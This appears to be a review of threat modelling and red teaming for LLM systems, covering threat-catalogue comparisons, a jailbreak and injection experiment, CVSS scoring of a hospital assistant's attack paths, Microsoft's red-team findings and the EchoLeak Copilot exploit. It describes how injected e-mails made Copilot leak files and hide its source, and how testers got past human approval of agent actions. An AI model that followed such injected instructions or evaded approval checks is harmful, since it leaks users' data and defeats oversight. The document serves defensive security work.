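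Some of the gaps could matter a lot to a company that sells market reports. The model could invent a sales figure (misinformation), or a link from an attacker's PDF could end up in a finished report (improper output handling). CREATUM also depends on outside suppliers for its models and platform, yet none of the methods identified a supply chain threat. A final check against OWASP's list would close these gaps with little extra work.

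The table has its own weaknesses because it depends on the researchers' judgement about which threat belonged to which category. They left a cell empty when the match was unclear, and other people might have decided differently. For example, AIaaS includes "evasion", which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or get around its intended processing. That is close to prompt injection, but they didn't count it as a match. They did count STRIDE's "tampering" as covering data poisoning, which AIaaS doesn't list.

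Some of the matches are also less relevant to CREATUM than they seem. The information disclosure matches for AIaaS and ADMIn are based largely on attempts to discover what data a model was trained on. CREATUM doesn't develop its own models, so it has more reason to worry about one customer's details appearing in another customer's report.

The scores may also be lower because the researchers analysed only the processes that use generative AI. This excluded the dashboard, one of the places where improper output handling could occur.

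Nobody attacked the system to check the results, so a filled cell shows only that a threat came up under that method. The study doesn't report whether CREATUM changed anything afterwards. It therefore gives partial evidence on the first of the four conditions, whether an assessment finds the flaw, and none on the other three.

### What the developers thought

Seven members of CREATUM's development team read a report on the three methods and rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort it would take. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. All three methods did worst on "socio-technical" threats, such as employees trusting the model's output too readily.

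The developers' written answers are more informative than the scores. They named prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as the most valuable threats the methods had identified. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", although the team had built a system that feeds strangers' PDFs to a language model. The same developer thought the team would not have noticed leaks through cloud services on its own. If this answer is typical, a development team can learn something important even from a method with large gaps.

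The ratings are weak evidence. The developers had read about the methods but not used them. The report they read included the OWASP comparison, in which ThreatFinderAI had the broadest coverage, and this may have influenced their scores. Three of the study's authors also work at CREATUM, so some respondents may have been rating their colleagues' work.

People who had used ThreatFinderAI were less positive about its ease of use. In its original trial, seven users rated its usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of 62. AIaaS also scored higher than ADMIn for finding relevant threats, even though it had missed prompt injection, which the same developers considered one of the most valuable findings. The researchers suggest that ADMIn lost points because a third of its catalogue concerns attacks on models, which CREATUM doesn't build.

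The developers said they would want templates, a short training session, a clear owner for the task and a link to their existing ticketing system before adopting a method. An owner and a ticketing link would also make the company more likely to fix the flaws it finds.

### An attack success rate that fell from 80% to 15%

In *STRIDE-AI* (May 2026), Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz went further than the Hamburg researchers and followed threat modelling with an attack test, a repair and a retest. They reinterpret each STRIDE category for AI. For example, tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around a model's safety training. Mauri and Damiani's 2021 method of the same name is unrelated.

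Their test system was a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. It ran in an isolated environment, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. The threat model listed the e-mails as a dangerous way in. The researchers then wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content.

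At first, 80% of attacks succeeded. The authors then removed markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put tags around the e-mails so that the model could tell the e-mails apart from its instructions. After that, 15% of attacks succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak (a user talks the model out of its rules) | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (an instruction in harmless-looking pieces) | 90% | 20% |
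| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The fall is too large to be due to chance. Even if only the 50 prompts, and not the 150 runs, count as separate tests, the true rate after the repair is probably between about 8% and 27%, far below 80%. But that range applies only to prompts like those 50. The paper describes no new attacks for the retest and doesn't say that anyone adapted the old ones to the new defences. A real attacker would reword them, for example as an ordinary complaint without markup, so the 15% is better read as a lower limit on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

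A 15% success rate is still high, because an attacker who sent ten hostile e-mails would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz accept that no current defence eliminates the risk, and they lower its rating only from "critical" to "medium".

Other details make the result harder to interpret. Both repairs concern documents and e-mails that the chatbot retrieves, whereas a direct jailbreak normally comes from the user's own message. The success rate for jailbreaks still fell by 60 percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain why. The percentages also don't quite fit the sample, because neither thirty runs nor ten prompts can give exactly 85% or 15%. The figures may have been rounded, since all are multiples of five, but the paper doesn't mention rounding.

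In the most alarming example, the chatbot answered a hostile e-mail by stating that it had made the sender an administrator and listing users with their passwords. The paper's description of the chatbot mentions no user database and no way to change anyone's access, so the model may have invented the whole reply. An invented reply would still count as a successful attack under the paper's definition, but it would not justify the highest impact score.

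The experiment's main weakness is that it measures the repairs and not the threat modelling. Tags and markup removal are common defences that a developer could have added without a threat model. Showing that STRIDE-AI helped would have required a second team to secure the same chatbot without using the method.

### The missing comparison

No controlled comparison seems to exist in which similar teams assess the same system and only some of them have an AI-specific catalogue. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, April 2025) noted that nobody had validated threat-modelling methods for applications with language models in industry. The Hamburg study is a start, but it compares three AI-specific methods with one another and has no group that used plain STRIDE.

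Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on a platform for medical data. Four experts first analysed the platform without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then analysed it with the tool, whose catalogue contains those 44 threats and 52 others. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat. This is encouraging, but picking threats from a list that contains the right answers is easier than thinking of them, and the researchers don't report how many irrelevant threats the users also picked. The study had no group of similar people working without the tool, so we can't tell how much the tool contributed.

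Two studies use LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE with seven types of threat. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) analysed a human-resources chatbot with the standard version and reviewed the research literature. They found enough missing to revise three of the seven types and add 100 examples from generative AI. They then tried the extended version on an assistant made up of several agents. Their additions show that the standard version had gaps, but they don't show how many more threats an ordinary team would find in the same system by using the extended version.

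*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do the analysis, drawing on LINDDUN and a separate catalogue of attacks on AI models. It labels each threat with the catalogue it came from. In one example, LINDDUN supplied the risk of sending biometric data unencrypted, and the AI catalogue supplied the risk that an attacker could reconstruct faces from stored data. A human analyst might have thought of the face-reconstruction attack without the AI catalogue, so the labels don't show that the catalogue was needed to find it.

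Newer methods could also do better than the three in the Hamburg study, whose literature search ended in June 2025. *Securing Agentic AI* (August 2025) applies a method called MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network, arguing that STRIDE cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. *ASTRIDE* (December 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on agents, including unsafe use of tools. Both deal with AI agents, where the older methods missed the risk of excessive agency.

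Threat modelling can be studied in controlled experiments. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) randomly assigned participants to four groups and asked them to judge which STRIDE threats were realistic in two scenarios, one about GitHub and one about the cloud software Kubernetes. Only some groups could consult a language model. Researchers could test AI-specific catalogues in the same way. They could give every participant the diagram of a system like CREATUM's, give half of them a catalogue, and then attack the system to see which of the threats each participant listed were real.

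## Scoring attack paths in a hospital assistant

A threat model can list dozens of threats, more than a team has time to deal with. Security teams often use a severity score to decide which to tackle first.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score whole attack paths instead of single threats. A path is the chain of steps from an attacker's first foothold to the final harm. Their example is a hospital assistant that they modelled but did not build. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. Software called an orchestrator then fetches health records, calls outside services such as translators and clinical databases, and prepares the LLM's prompt.

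The researchers had already applied STRIDE to this design in earlier work. Here they organise the threats under three attacker goals:

- *Altering care:* The assistant gives unsafe advice, for example a wrong dose.
- *Leaking records:* Someone obtains patients' health records without permission.
- *Blocking access:* Clinicians can't get records or advice in time, for example because an attacker has flooded the assistant with long prompts.

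### A small tree for the leak

An attack-defence tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it underneath. Some steps are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others must all be completed, sometimes in a fixed order. Analysts attach each defence to the step it makes harder.

The study includes a simplified tree for leaking records. With defences from the study's fuller analysis, it looks like this:

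- Goal: leak patient records
  - First, gain control of what reaches the model, in one of two ways:
    - misuse a legitimate account (defence: narrower permissions for each role)
    - intercept a user's web session (defence: stricter certificate checks)
  - Then inject a prompt that makes the model reveal records (defence: clean up the text and mark off outside material)

### From four ratings to one score

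Nagaraja and Bahsi score the tree with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score, out of 10, combines how easy a flaw is to use (exploitability) with how much harm it does (impact). Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but they chose version 3.1 because most of the published flaws they wanted for comparison have 3.1 ratings.

The formula for exploitability multiplies four ratings:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

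| Factor | What the analyst rates | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions, such as exact timing | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
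| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as click a link | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

An attacker who misuses an ordinary account works over the network and needs low privileges but no action from anyone else. If attack complexity is low, the exploitability score E is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.8. If it is high, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and E falls to about 1.6. The easiest possible attack has an E of 3.89.

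Nagaraja and Bahsi then combine the scores of the steps. They take the highest score among alternative steps, because an attacker will choose the easiest way in, and the lowest score among steps that must be done together or in order, because the hardest step limits the whole path.

The final step follows a special rule. It keeps its own ratings for attack vector, privileges and user interaction, but its complexity depends on the entry routes. If most routes have low complexity, so does the final step. Otherwise, including in a tie, its complexity is high.

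With the study's ratings for each step, the small tree works out as follows:

1. *Entry:* Misusing an account has an E of 2.84. Intercepting a session needs no privileges but has high complexity, which gives 2.22. The maximum is 2.84.
2. *Injection:* This step works over the network and needs no privileges or user action. One entry route has low complexity and the other high, so the tie makes the injection's complexity high, and its E is 2.22.
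3. *Whole path:* The minimum of 2.84 and 2.22 is 2.22.
4. *Impact:* A leak does high damage to confidentiality, which has a weight of 0.56, and none to the integrity or availability of the records. CVSS calculates 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)], or 3.60.
5. *Score:* 2.22 + 3.60 is 5.82, which CVSS rounds up to 5.9. That is in the "medium" band, from 4.0 to 6.9.

The method adds impact only once, at the attacker's goal, because the same step can lead to different harms. An attacker who hijacks a doctor's session could change a dose or copy a record. The hijacking is equally easy in both cases, and counting its harm separately would count part of the damage twice.

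### Shared weak points and the cost of defences

The three full trees have 15 main branches. Thirteen of them score 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale. The other two are intercepting a web session to alter care, which scores 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, which scores 6.5.

Several weaknesses appear in more than one tree. Weak authentication, poor separation between users' sessions and prompt injection can each help an attacker reach any of the three goals. An injected instruction, for example, could change a treatment suggestion, reveal a record or send the assistant into an endless loop. Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that defences at shared points can weaken many attacks at once.

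Fixing only one shared weakness might not change a hospital's scores. In the tree for blocking access, an attacker who can't exploit weak authentication can instead send unlimited requests through an unprotected interface, which also has an E of 3.89. Under the study's rules, better authentication alone would therefore leave all seven scores in that tree unchanged.

To compare defences, the researchers change the ratings of the steps that each defence protects and recalculate. They also rate each defence's cost from 1 (a small change by one engineer) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme or a lasting burden on staff). For prompt injection that alters care, they start with five entry routes: stolen logins, infected computers, malicious users, stolen access keys and intercepted sessions.

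| Defences | E for the path | Score | Cost levels of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect one route, by tying sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five routes | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guard only the injection step | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five routes, and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to approved devices makes it much harder to attack through an infected computer, which was the easiest route. Attackers can still steal a login or misuse their own account, so the score falls by only one point. Guarding the injection step lowers the score further because every route leads to that step.

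Human approval has the highest cost level but doesn't lower the score once the hospital has protected all five routes. Getting in is then as hard as getting an injected action past the approval step, and the minimum stays at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions. By their formula, approval would lower the score to 5.3 if the hospital had guarded only the injection step and left the entry routes unchanged, but the study doesn't include that combination.

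The best place to spend money also differs between paths. For attacks that tamper with the orchestrator, guarding only the final step lowers the score to 5.3, the same as protecting all three entry routes. Hospitals can use such comparisons to avoid paying for a second defence that would not lower the path's score further.

The cost column gives the range of cost levels for individual measures, not their total. Protecting all five routes takes six measures, including the device check, which is the only measure in the one-route option. Because the column doesn't add the costs up, protecting all five appears to cost no more than protecting one. A hospital would have to estimate the total itself.

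### A score that falls while a route stays open

The majority vote can make a system look safer than it is. In one of the study's examples, an attacker has two low-complexity entry routes, and the final step has an E of 2.8. The defender makes one route harder and leaves the other unchanged. The vote is now tied, so the final step's complexity becomes high and its E falls to 1.6. If that step limits the path, the score for a records leak drops from 6.5 to 5.3.

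The attacker can still use the other route, which is as easy as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that a harder foothold usually leaves an attacker with less freedom to carry out the next step. That may be true for an attacker who takes the hardened route, but their rule for alternatives assumes that attackers choose the easiest one. They also call it "conservative" to count ties as high, but counting them as low would be more cautious for a defender because it gives the higher risk score.

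The small leak tree behaves even more oddly, because its score falls when the attacker gains an option. If misusing an account were the only way in, the vote would be low, the path's E would be 2.84 and the score would be 6.5. Adding the interception route lowers the score to 5.9. A team could therefore improve its result just by thinking of another difficult attack.

The same thing can happen in the full tree for prompt injection, where four of the five routes have low complexity. Suppose the hospital makes stolen logins and infected computers harder to use. Three routes then have high complexity, so the vote changes to high and the score falls from 7.5 to 5.9. A malicious employee with a valid account can still type the same hostile prompt, and that route would score 6.5 on its own.

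Analysts could fix this by scoring each route together with its own version of the final step and taking the highest result. The small leak tree would then score 6.5 with or without interception, and adding an attack route could never lower the score.

### Borrowed ratings and assumed defences

The ratings are also uncertain. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a comparable flaw in the public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and copied its exploitability ratings. When several flaws fitted, they used the one easiest to exploit. When none did, they reasoned by analogy. This makes their choices easy to trace, but some comparisons are strained. An employee who types a hostile prompt into the assistant doesn't need a software bug, yet this step gets the ratings of a published software flaw.

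The researchers also assumed the effects of the defences. Cleaning up the text of a prompt lowers the score because they change the injection's complexity from low to high. They didn't attack the assistant, so they have no evidence that the measure would stop any particular share of attacks. Unlike measured attack success rates, the formula also can't distinguish a defence that blocks half of all attempts from one that blocks 99%, because it has only two levels of complexity.

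Some useful defences can't change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alerts and logging out of the calculation because these don't make a single successful attack harder. A hospital that notices a leak within a minute would get the same score as one that finds out a year later. They also keep the impact fixed when they compare defences. If the hospital limited each session to one patient's records, a successful attacker might get one record instead of ten thousand, but the impact would still be 3.60. This is a serious omission, because David C's main advice on prompt injection is to limit what a tricked model can reach.

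A single choice by the rater can also affect scores more than real differences between attacks do. CVSS gives a higher score when a flaw in one system can harm another. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that all harm stays within the assistant's own system, so an easy attack that extracts confidential data scores 7.5. An earlier study, described below, used the same ratings for exploitability and confidentiality but assumed that extracted data could be used against other systems or people, so it gave such attacks 8.6.

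### Why so many attacks get the same score

In that earlier study, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) found that CVSS scores barely differ between individual attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight for each of seven types, including prompt injection, data poisoning and two kinds of jailbreak. Three language models rated every attack under CVSS and three other scoring systems, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning.

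The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most needed no privileges or user action. Attack complexity was the only CVSS factor that varied much. For example, of the eight evasion attacks, which use altered inputs to mislead a model, five had low complexity and scored 7.5, while three had high complexity and scored 5.9.

Similar attacks should get similar scores, so low variation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The CVSS scores for the eight poisoning attacks also varied fairly widely, from 5.3 to 9.3. To show that the scores are misleading, Mansour Bahar and Wazan would have needed an independent measure of how much harm each attack does, which they didn't have.

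The three models used as raters are another weak point. They rated nine known software flaws, and their combined ratings completely matched the published CVSS ratings for seven. But rating new attacks on language models is harder, since the flaws' CVE numbers date from 2014 to 2019 and the models could have seen the published ratings in their training data.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the lack of variation comes from scoring attacks in isolation, and that CVSS can separate them once analysts combine them into paths. Their own starting scores don't support this, since 13 of their 15 branches are tied at 7.5. They acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to studying systems that attackers can reach over a network, assuming no defences, and giving every goal one high impact. They add that equal scores don't mean equal risks, because the trees show which part of the system each attack exploits.

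Their reply is convincing for a hospital that has already chosen a path and wants to compare defences, because the scores then range from 7.5 to 5.3. It is much less convincing for a hospital that must choose which of the 13 tied branches to work on first. That choice is even harder because a wrong dose that could kill a patient and a leak of that patient's records both have an impact of 3.60.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), the researchers' companion paper, has a scale that can make this distinction. It rates the same assistant's risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. Impact is 5 for life-threatening harm and 3 for harm to one patient who can recover. Likelihood is based on the most feasible path, so adding a more difficult one shouldn't lower it. But analysts have to judge how much technical skill and knowledge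 of hospital procedures an attacker would need, so two hospitals could easily score the same attack differently.

### Scoring systems designed for AI

OWASP is adapting CVSS to agents through its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security company Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

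According to Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a risk score for the agent, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for existing defences. The result is meant to reflect what the agent can do in its setting. Suppose two hospitals have assistants with the same prompt injection flaw, but one assistant can only draft a summary and the other can change prescriptions. Both could get the same exploitability rating under CVSS 3.1, but AIVSS lets the assessor account for the second assistant's extra powers.

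AIVSS still depends heavily on expert judgement. OWASP rates agents on ten factors that can amplify a risk, and its document includes a caveat about ordinal scales. On such a scale, a 4 ranks above a 2 but isn't necessarily twice as bad, so arithmetic on the scores can make them look more precise than they are. The same caution applies to the companion paper, which multiplies likelihood by impact.

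The document also lists ten core risks for agents, which experts ranked from most to least severe. Tool misuse comes first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last. In OWASP's top ten for agents, released three months earlier, goal hijack comes first. The two lists have different categories and purposes, but a hospital could address goal manipulation first or last depending on which list it used to set priorities.

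Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a newer draft proposal for scoring jailbreaks, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Assessors give a jailbreak 0 to 3 points each for how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets 0 for capability gain, so a jailbreak's rating could change as other tools improve.

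The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. Its framework also covers a different risk from the one the hospital is assessing. A prompt that makes the assistant reveal one patient's diagnosis may not help anyone carry out cyberattacks, but the disclosure is still a serious breach for that patient.

### Severity and the chance of an attack

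Exploitability describes how easy an attack would be for someone who tried it, not how many people will try, so a high severity score doesn't mean that an attack is likely. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate likelihood but don't compare their scores with real incidents. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether scores differ between attacks, not whether attackers prefer the ones with higher scores. Their sample would have been poorly suited to testing attackers' preferences, because they classed 53 of the 56 attacks as having a proof of concept, a category separate from active exploitation.

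The organisation that maintains CVSS also offers a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. It covers only flaws with a CVE number, which a weakness in one hospital's own assistant would not normally have. The hospital could look up the estimate for a known flaw in its web server, but for an instruction hidden in a patient's message it would have to rely on its own tests and records of attempted attacks.

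## Microsoft's red team and the flaw that outsiders found in Copilot

Microsoft has had a permanent team for attacking its own AI systems since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) explains how the team works and what it has learned. In the month the paper was published, researchers at a security start-up told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, leak a company's confidential files.

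### What the team tests

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. These were either models, which usually run in the cloud, or systems built around a model, such as copilots (Microsoft's word for assistants), plugins and features of existing apps. Two systems that use the same model can have very different weaknesses, because an attacker can also attack through the databases, filters and other software around it.

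In 2021 the team mainly tested application security. Since then it has spent a growing share of its operations on harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. The total of 100 products therefore includes tests for harmful content as well as security assessments.

### How the team describes a finding

The team describes each finding in five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Where possible, it matches the techniques to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident.

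Bullwinkel and colleagues introduce the scheme with a hypothetical attack on an e-mail assistant. The table sets it beside two of their real cases:

| | E-mail assistant (hypothetical) | Image jailbreak | Video flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A copilot that summarises e-mails | A model that takes images and text and replies in text | An AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user | An attacker |
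| Technique | Hide instructions in an e-mail | Write the harmful request on an image | Exploit an outdated video component |
| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | Too little safety training on images | Server-side request forgery |
| Impact | A malicious link that could steal data or install malware | Content that helps with illegal activities | Higher privileges in the system |

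The image jailbreak is specific to AI. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they put the instructions on a picture. A test that used only typed prompts would have made the model look safer than it was. The paper doesn't give the success rate for either method, so the difference could be large or modest.

The video flaw has little to do with AI. The application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video, which had a known weakness called server-side request forgery. In this kind of attack, an outsider gets a server to send a request on their behalf, which may reach internal machines that the outsider can't. According to Microsoft, an attacker could have used the flaw to gain higher privileges. The usual repair is to update the component and cut it off from the internal network. A red team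 that sent the application only hostile prompts would probably have missed the flaw.

### From scoping to retest

The paper and Microsoft's own summary of it describe work that runs roughly as follows:

1. *Choose the harm.* The team first asks what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model deserves more attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a novel.
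2. *Work backwards.* The testers list the ways in which an attacker could cause that harm.
3. *Attack.* In one operation, testers wrote prompts in languages for which models have little training data, and so learned which internal functions the system had. They then used indirect prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them private user data.
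4. *Hand over.* The red team only finds problems. The team that builds the product has the job, and the staff, to fix them.
5. *Repeat.* Microsoft recommends several "break-fix" rounds of attack, measurement and repair.

Testers have no reason to play down a flaw that someone else will have to fix. But because they don't make the repairs, even a good red team can't guarantee a safer product. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many rounds a typical product goes through, or who decides whether it can launch with a finding still open.

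### People and PyRIT

As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and released it as open source in 2024. PyRIT can generate prompts, run attacks and score the replies. If a tester finds that a hidden instruction in a CV works about once in ten attempts, PyRIT could send 200 variations overnight and show which wordings work more often, while the tester looks for another way to attack the system.

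A person still has to choose the target and decide which results matter, although some AI developers have since trained models to devise attacks themselves. Microsoft considers language models good enough to recognise hate speech in a reply, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. It also wants people to judge replies to users in distress and harms that depend on local culture.

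Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped the team find important flaws faster and cover more risks. That is plausible for attacks that need many repetitions, but they publish no comparison of operations with and without the tool.

### Lessons for other assessors

Four of the paper's eight lessons apply directly to security assessment. The first is to start from what the system can do. For example, attackers sometimes write instructions in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A large model may decode the string and follow the instructions, but a small one can't decode it, so testing the small one this way is a waste of time. This is also a good reason for a company to test again when it changes models. If the recruiters' employer replaces a small model with a better one, an attack that it sensibly left out of last year's tests may start to work.

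Another lesson is that simple attacks are often enough. Academic researchers have developed methods that use a model's internal numbers to calculate the input most likely to produce a chosen output. These methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Microsoft's testers found that handwritten prompts often worked as well or better. The paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied web pages that had fooled an AI phishing detector and found that the criminals had mostly used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. An employer can therefore begin testing its recruiting assistant without a machine learning specialist.

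Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes results easy to compare, but it measures only the harms its designers had in mind. It also tends to test the model without the system around it, so hostile questions would not reveal, for example, that the chat window sends data to strangers when it loads a picture.

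Finally, the work of securing AI systems is never complete. Microsoft aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain from it. This is sensible for attacks that take fresh effort each time, but much harder to achieve when the same e-mail would work on thousands of companies.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper shows how much work the team does but not how effective that work is. It doesn't count findings by severity, give repair times or list flaws that the team missed. Readers can't tell whether the 80 operations found 20 serious flaws or 2,000, or whether product teams fixed them within a week or a year. The five case studies show what red teaming can find, but the team chose them, and a team that missed half of all serious flaws could have written up the same five.

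Microsoft has good reasons to withhold some of this information, since a list of open flaws would help attackers. Publishing totals for repaired flaws would be less risky and far more useful to anyone trying to judge whether such a programme works.

More recent figures also measure activity. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which exceeds the minimum the paper gives for the whole period from 2021 to October 2024. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. At the earlier rate of about 1.25 products per operation, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or 5% of the number reviewed. The comparison is rough because the periods only partly overlap and some reviews may concern the same product, but most of the reviewed features probably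 never had a red-team operation of their own.

### A year of attacks on agents

In April 2025 the red team published a list of ways in which AI agents can fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the list drew partly on tests of the company's own agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it in June 2026, after twelve months of attacks on agents already in use. The update adds seven categories:

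- *Supply chain compromise:* a plugin or tool description from a supplier contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.
- *Goal hijacking:* instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- *Trust escalation between agents:* one agent falsely claims a role or permission, and another believes it.
- *Visual attacks:* an agent that operates a computer screen reads text or buttons that a person wouldn't notice.
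- *Session contamination:* false information early in a long task influences later steps.
- *Plugin and protocol abuse:* an attacker exploits the standards that connect models to tools, above all the Model Context Protocol.
- *Capability disclosure:* the agent reveals which tools it has, or what triggers a request for human approval.

The testers succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval. Sometimes they wore people down with requests until they approved without reading, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to question. Where the model itself decided when to ask for approval, the testers could influence that decision. In several tests, text from outside led to stolen data or access to further systems without any human action beyond starting the agent.

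These findings weaken a common defence, human approval of an assistant's actions. The recruiters' employer might require a recruiter to approve every e-mail the assistant sends. But if the assistant writes the approval request, a hidden instruction in a CV can make it describe a data leak as "send interview details". Microsoft therefore recommends generating the request from the actual tool call, which would show the outside address and the attached file. It also wants fixed rules, not the model, to decide when approval is necessary.

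Indirect prompt injection was still the most reliable way to break in, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. Before their most damaging attacks, they often got the system to reveal details of its design, in many cases just by asking. System prompts and tool lists are therefore useful to attackers.

Microsoft gives these frequencies in words, such as "very high", and doesn't state how many systems the team attacked or how many attempts it made. Readers therefore can't tell whether the team got past approval in most systems or did so repeatedly in one badly designed system. The agents were already in use, so at least some of these weaknesses had survived whatever checks came before launch.

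Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a new tool that turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can rerun whenever a system changes. These tests could detect a fix that stops working after a model update, but they would not by themselves find a new way to cause the same harm.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot functions. The flaw they found has the official number CVE-2025-32711, and they named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account. In outline, the attack worked like this:

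1. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail with no malware. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injection doesn't recognise them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the company's files and messages for relevant material and finds the e-mail.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but the filter missed some ways of writing them.
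4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would pass the request on to the attacker's server, with the confidential information in the address.

The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything, which is why Aim called it a "zero-click" attack. But they did have to ask Copilot about a subject that led it to retrieve the e-mail. Aim made this more likely by covering many office topics in one long e-mail. Aim also wrote in the e-mail that its reader should never refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

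The chain combined a weakness of language models, confusing an e-mail with an instruction, with a conventional web security problem, an approved service that forwarded requests. The second was related to the video flaw. Each defence looked reasonable by itself, but the attack worked because the researchers bypassed every one and chained the bypasses together.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government record, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US vulnerability database rates it 7.5 ("high"), according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score is based on the assumption that the harm stays within one system, as were the 7.5 scores for 13 of the hospital assistant's 15 attack branches.

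### From report to repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first repair in April, then found further problems in May, according to Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full repair to the same month. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the repair before publishing, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

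Microsoft fixed the flaw about four months after it was reported, and disclosure came after about five. Gruss called the delay very long for a flaw of this kind. He said this was partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. A company can shorten this step by deciding in advance who is responsible for prompt injection reports and what they may switch off in an emergency.

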